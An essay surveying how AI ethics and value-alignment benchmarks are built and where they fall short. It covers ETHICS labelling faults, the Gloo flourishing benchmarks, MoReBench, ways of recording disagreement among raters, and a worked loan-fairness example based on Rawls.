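LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers ask how well a system aligns with some set of values, instead of how ethical it is. They think values are plainly relative, so anyone who makes a claim about alignment has to say which values they mean, and whose.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79 per cent did not define or describe values, and 91 per cent did not say which group's values they meant. Yet 90 per cent treated values as measurable, mostly by recording which of two answers a rater preferred. These figures are approximate, since the reviewers agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values.

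Naming the values makes a claim clearer, but doesn't establish whether those values are good. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a record of preferences can't distinguish progress from arbitrary change. When a society rejects slavery, the record shows only that its preferences have shifted. A system that matched the society's values before and after the change could get the same alignment score both times. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that someone still has to work out which values are appropriate. Their proposal prevents researchers from using the word "ethical" to obscure that question, but doesn't answer it.

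### Disagreement and measurement

LaCroix and Luccioni's argument doesn't depend on moral relativism, the view that what is right varies with the society or person judging. It starts from disagreement, but disagreement alone doesn't make measurement impossible. Doctors disagree about many diagnoses, but examiners can still test their skill on cases where the illness later became clear. Moral questions have no such later confirmation, but some are easy. A system that encourages a desperate teenager to hurt himself has answered badly by almost any moral theory. A benchmark of easy cases could show that a system is bad in some respect, much as Jamieson's clear cases of moral progress could expose a bad index. Such a benchmark could not rank two systems that passed every case.

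Rejecting realism wouldn't rule out every ethics benchmark either. Expressivists can still mark a system's moral answers right or wrong, and error theorists can report how well it met a stated standard. Neither can claim that an answer is correct independently of anyone's outlook. LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is strong against a benchmark whose makers do claim this, because those makers would first have to defend realism.

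Measurement does not require agreed answers. Researchers measure health and well-being without agreeing on how bad blindness is compared with death, or on what well-being is. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) say in *Measuring the right thing* that health, well-being and safety are hard to capture in metrics, just as fairness is.

LaCroix and Luccioni could accept this comparison, since health researchers publish their severity weights and anyone can dispute them. They could add that a healthy person may still be badly off in other ways, whereas calling a decision ethical is often a final verdict on it. That is a good reason to avoid a single score for ethics, but not to avoid separate scores for honesty, say, or for keeping secrets.

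Scores of this kind can guide a choice without any theory of what makes moral claims true. Suppose a hospital wants a system that never reveals one patient's details to another. One system follows this rule in 99 per cent of tests and a rival follows it in 93 per cent. If the two systems are otherwise similar, the hospital has good reason to prefer the first. The result depends on the hospital's rule, but the hospital accepts that rule. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves allow that researchers could perhaps benchmark agreement with social conventions, as long as they don't call the result ethics.

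### Faults in existing tests

Some ethics benchmarks also do badly by their own standards. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, examined ETHICS, which they call probably the most-cited dataset for testing the ethical capabilities of language models. It has prompts based on utilitarianism, on deontology (the family of theories centred on duties) and on virtue ethics. They relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each category, and these were the most common faults:

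| Category | Fault | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | The auditors disagreed with the label | 19% |
| Utilitarianism | The prompt needs more context | 17% |
| Deontology | The prompt needs more context | 8% |
| Deontology | The prompt doesn't test ethical reasoning | 18% |

The utilitarian prompts ask which of two situations is more pleasant, although many utilitarians think that other things matter besides pleasure. Some of the deontology prompts test no ethical reasoning and require only knowledge of what is physically possible. To invent an example, a system can reject the excuse "I can't feed your cat because it has moved to the moon" without knowing anything about duties.

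Bad labels can also make a better system score lower. If 19 per cent of the utilitarian labels are wrong, a system that judged every pair correctly would score about 81 per cent, while one that copied all the original labellers' mistakes would score 100. The 19 per cent is an estimate from a small sample, so the true share of wrong labels could be several points higher or lower. The estimate also depends on the judgement of two auditors, though both trained as philosophers, unlike the people who made the labels.

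Kierans and colleagues identify a different problem by distinguishing between knowing what people value and being able to apply a moral norm. To test knowledge of values, researchers can ask a system a moral question and compare its answer with the answers a given population would give. To test the application of norms, researchers can give the system a question and a moral theory, and check whether it reaches a judgement by a valid argument from the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. A system could pass either test and fail the other.

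Kierans and colleagues reviewed existing benchmarks and concluded that most record which values a system endorses but not how it applies norms. Many use questionnaires from moral psychology about concerns such as care and fairness. If a system rates harm as very important, we don't know how it would act on that concern. A utilitarian would add up everyone's harms, a Kantian would refuse to use anyone merely as a means, and a virtue ethicist would ask what a compassionate person would do.

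They also cite a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues gave language models two such questionnaires. The models answered each one consistently, but the values they endorsed in the abstract conflicted with their judgements about concrete wrongdoing. This is a reason not to use the values a system endorses to predict how it will judge particular cases.

### Benchmarks of human flourishing

Researchers can answer part of LaCroix and Luccioni's objection by publishing a set of principles and scoring AI systems against them. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025), from the technology company Gloo and its partners, does this with a benchmark that covers seven dimensions of flourishing: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

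Six of the dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose five because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, and he included financial stability because it helps people keep the others. He regarded religious community as a path to flourishing, not as a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith because it is central to many people's lives, and because surveys suggest that people grounded in faith tend to flourish more in other ways. The surveys fit VanderWeele's view at least as well, since people with faith should also flourish more if faith is a path to flourishing.

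The benchmark has 1,229 questions. Some have correct answers, and others ask for advice, which language models mark using a published rubric. The score for each dimension combines three results:

- the share of factual questions answered correctly
- the quality of advice on that dimension
- how well advice on other subjects takes the dimension into account.

Both the score for each dimension and the overall score are geometric means, so a very low result is hard to make up for elsewhere. The best system in the first tests, OpenAI's o3, got 72 overall:

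| Character | Relationships | Happiness | Meaning | Health | Finances | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 79 | 68 | 66 | 83 | 88 | 43 |

The choice of dimensions affected o3's score more than the rule for combining them. An arithmetic mean would have given o3 about 73, while leaving out the faith dimension would have raised its score to 78.

The rubric also contains value judgements. It gives harmful advice, useless answers and refusals the same score of zero, although many people would think harmful advice much worse than none. Hilliard and colleagues set a target of 90, which they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". They graded only what the systems wrote, and did not check whether anyone who followed the advice flourished.

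Other experts have chosen different dimensions. In October 2025 the MIT Media Lab brought together 80 specialists to develop ways of assessing how AI affects human flourishing. Their three dimensions were reasoning and agency, curiosity and learning, and healthy emotional and social lives, and did not include money or faith.

Gloo later tested how much the choice of standard affects the scores. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) scored 20 systems on the same 807 questions by two standards, a Christian one and a pluralist one that seeks common ground between worldviews.

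| System | Pluralist standard | Christian standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 85 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 84 | 67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 | 70 |
| Average of all 20 | 78 | 61 |

Grok 4 shared first place by the pluralist standard, but Qwen3 came first by the Christian one. The average fell by 31 points for faith and by only 5 for health, where Christian and secular advice overlap. In one example, someone asks how to forgive a friend. An answer that recommends forgiveness as a way to heal scores well by the pluralist standard, but it has to connect forgiveness with Scripture and God's grace to score well by the Christian one.

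Skytland and colleagues conclude that the systems are not neutral between worldviews and default to a kind of secularism. But the scores would probably have fallen anyway, because the Christian standard rewards religious reasons even when the user hasn't asked for them. Skytland and colleagues acknowledge that the systems can write from a Christian viewpoint on request. A church choosing a system might learn more from testing how well each one writes from that viewpoint when told who will use it.

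AI companies also publish principles for their systems, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues object that principles written as ordinary text lack the structure people need to reason reliably from them to new cases. Suppose a system's principles require it to be honest and kind, and a user asks what it thinks of a bad poem he has written for his dying mother. Two graders could accept both principles and still give the same answer different marks.

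### Marking the reasoning

Another approach is to score a system's reasoning and leave the verdict open. According to Kierans and colleagues, the 2025 benchmark MoReBench does this with a separate list of criteria for each scenario. For example, suppose a woman asks whether to report her brother for drunk driving. The criteria might include recognising the danger to other people, considering what she owes her brother, and suggesting ways to stop him from driving drunk again. An answer that advises her to report him and one that advises against it could both get full marks.

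Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so MoReBench adjusts for length. Kierans and colleagues object that this rewards brief answers that satisfy the criteria without showing much reasoning. If the score were simply the number of criteria met per 100 words, an answer that met eight criteria in 400 words would score 2, while one that met five in 200 words would score 2.5. A system can also gain marks by mentioning a consideration and then ignoring it. And the criteria reflect somebody's view of what matters, so an answer gets no credit for raising an important point they leave out.

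### Keeping the disagreement

Test makers can also record disagreement among raters instead of treating one answer as correct. Kierans and colleagues mention new benchmarks that test whether a system captures the range of moral opinion in a population. Suppose 60 per cent of people think parents may read a teenager's messages and 40 per cent think they may not. An ordinary benchmark might label "they may" as correct. A newer one could give full marks to a system that reported the split, and fewer to one that presented the majority view as unanimous.

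The result depends on whom the researchers ask. If 90 per cent of people in one country approve and 30 per cent in another do, an equal sample from both gives 60 per cent, which describes neither country. Knowing the split also doesn't help a parent decide whether to read the messages.

### Justifying a metric by its purpose

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp offer a way to argue for one metric over another. They start with a concept, such as fairness, and ask what purpose it serves. They then choose the conception, or specific interpretation, that best serves that purpose in the situation. Finally, they look for a metric that captures what matters under that conception.

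Their main example is a bank that uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. The bank could aim to approve the same share of applicants in each group, or to have the same false positive rate, which here is the share of those unable to repay who get a loan anyway. It usually can't do both. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in group A and 400 in group B could repay:

| | Group A | Group B, same false positive rate | Group B, same approval rate |
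|---|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 800 | 500 | 800 |
| Loans repaid | 760 | 380 | At most 400 |
| Loans not repaid | 40 | 120 | At least 400 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | At least 67% |

Equal approval rates would give group B 300 more loans, but at most 20 of these would go to people who could repay them.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use John Rawls's conception of justice, on which economic inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Simulations by other researchers suggest that loans people can't repay do them the most damage, and that equal approval rates can leave a disadvantaged group worse off than before. On Rawls's view, then, the bank should compare false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, false negatives may matter more, because patients whose illness a system misses go untreated.

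Critics can dispute specific parts of this method, such as the simulations, the choice of Rawls, or the purpose of the concept. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the loan example assumes Rawls's account, and they think fairness often needs several metrics. For instance, a lottery would give every job applicant an equal chance but would ignore who could do the job.

Someone who thinks the purpose of fairness is to end a group's long exclusion from credit might still prefer equal approval rates. The figures can't prove her wrong, but they show that equal approval rates would leave at least 280 more people in group B with debts they couldn't repay.
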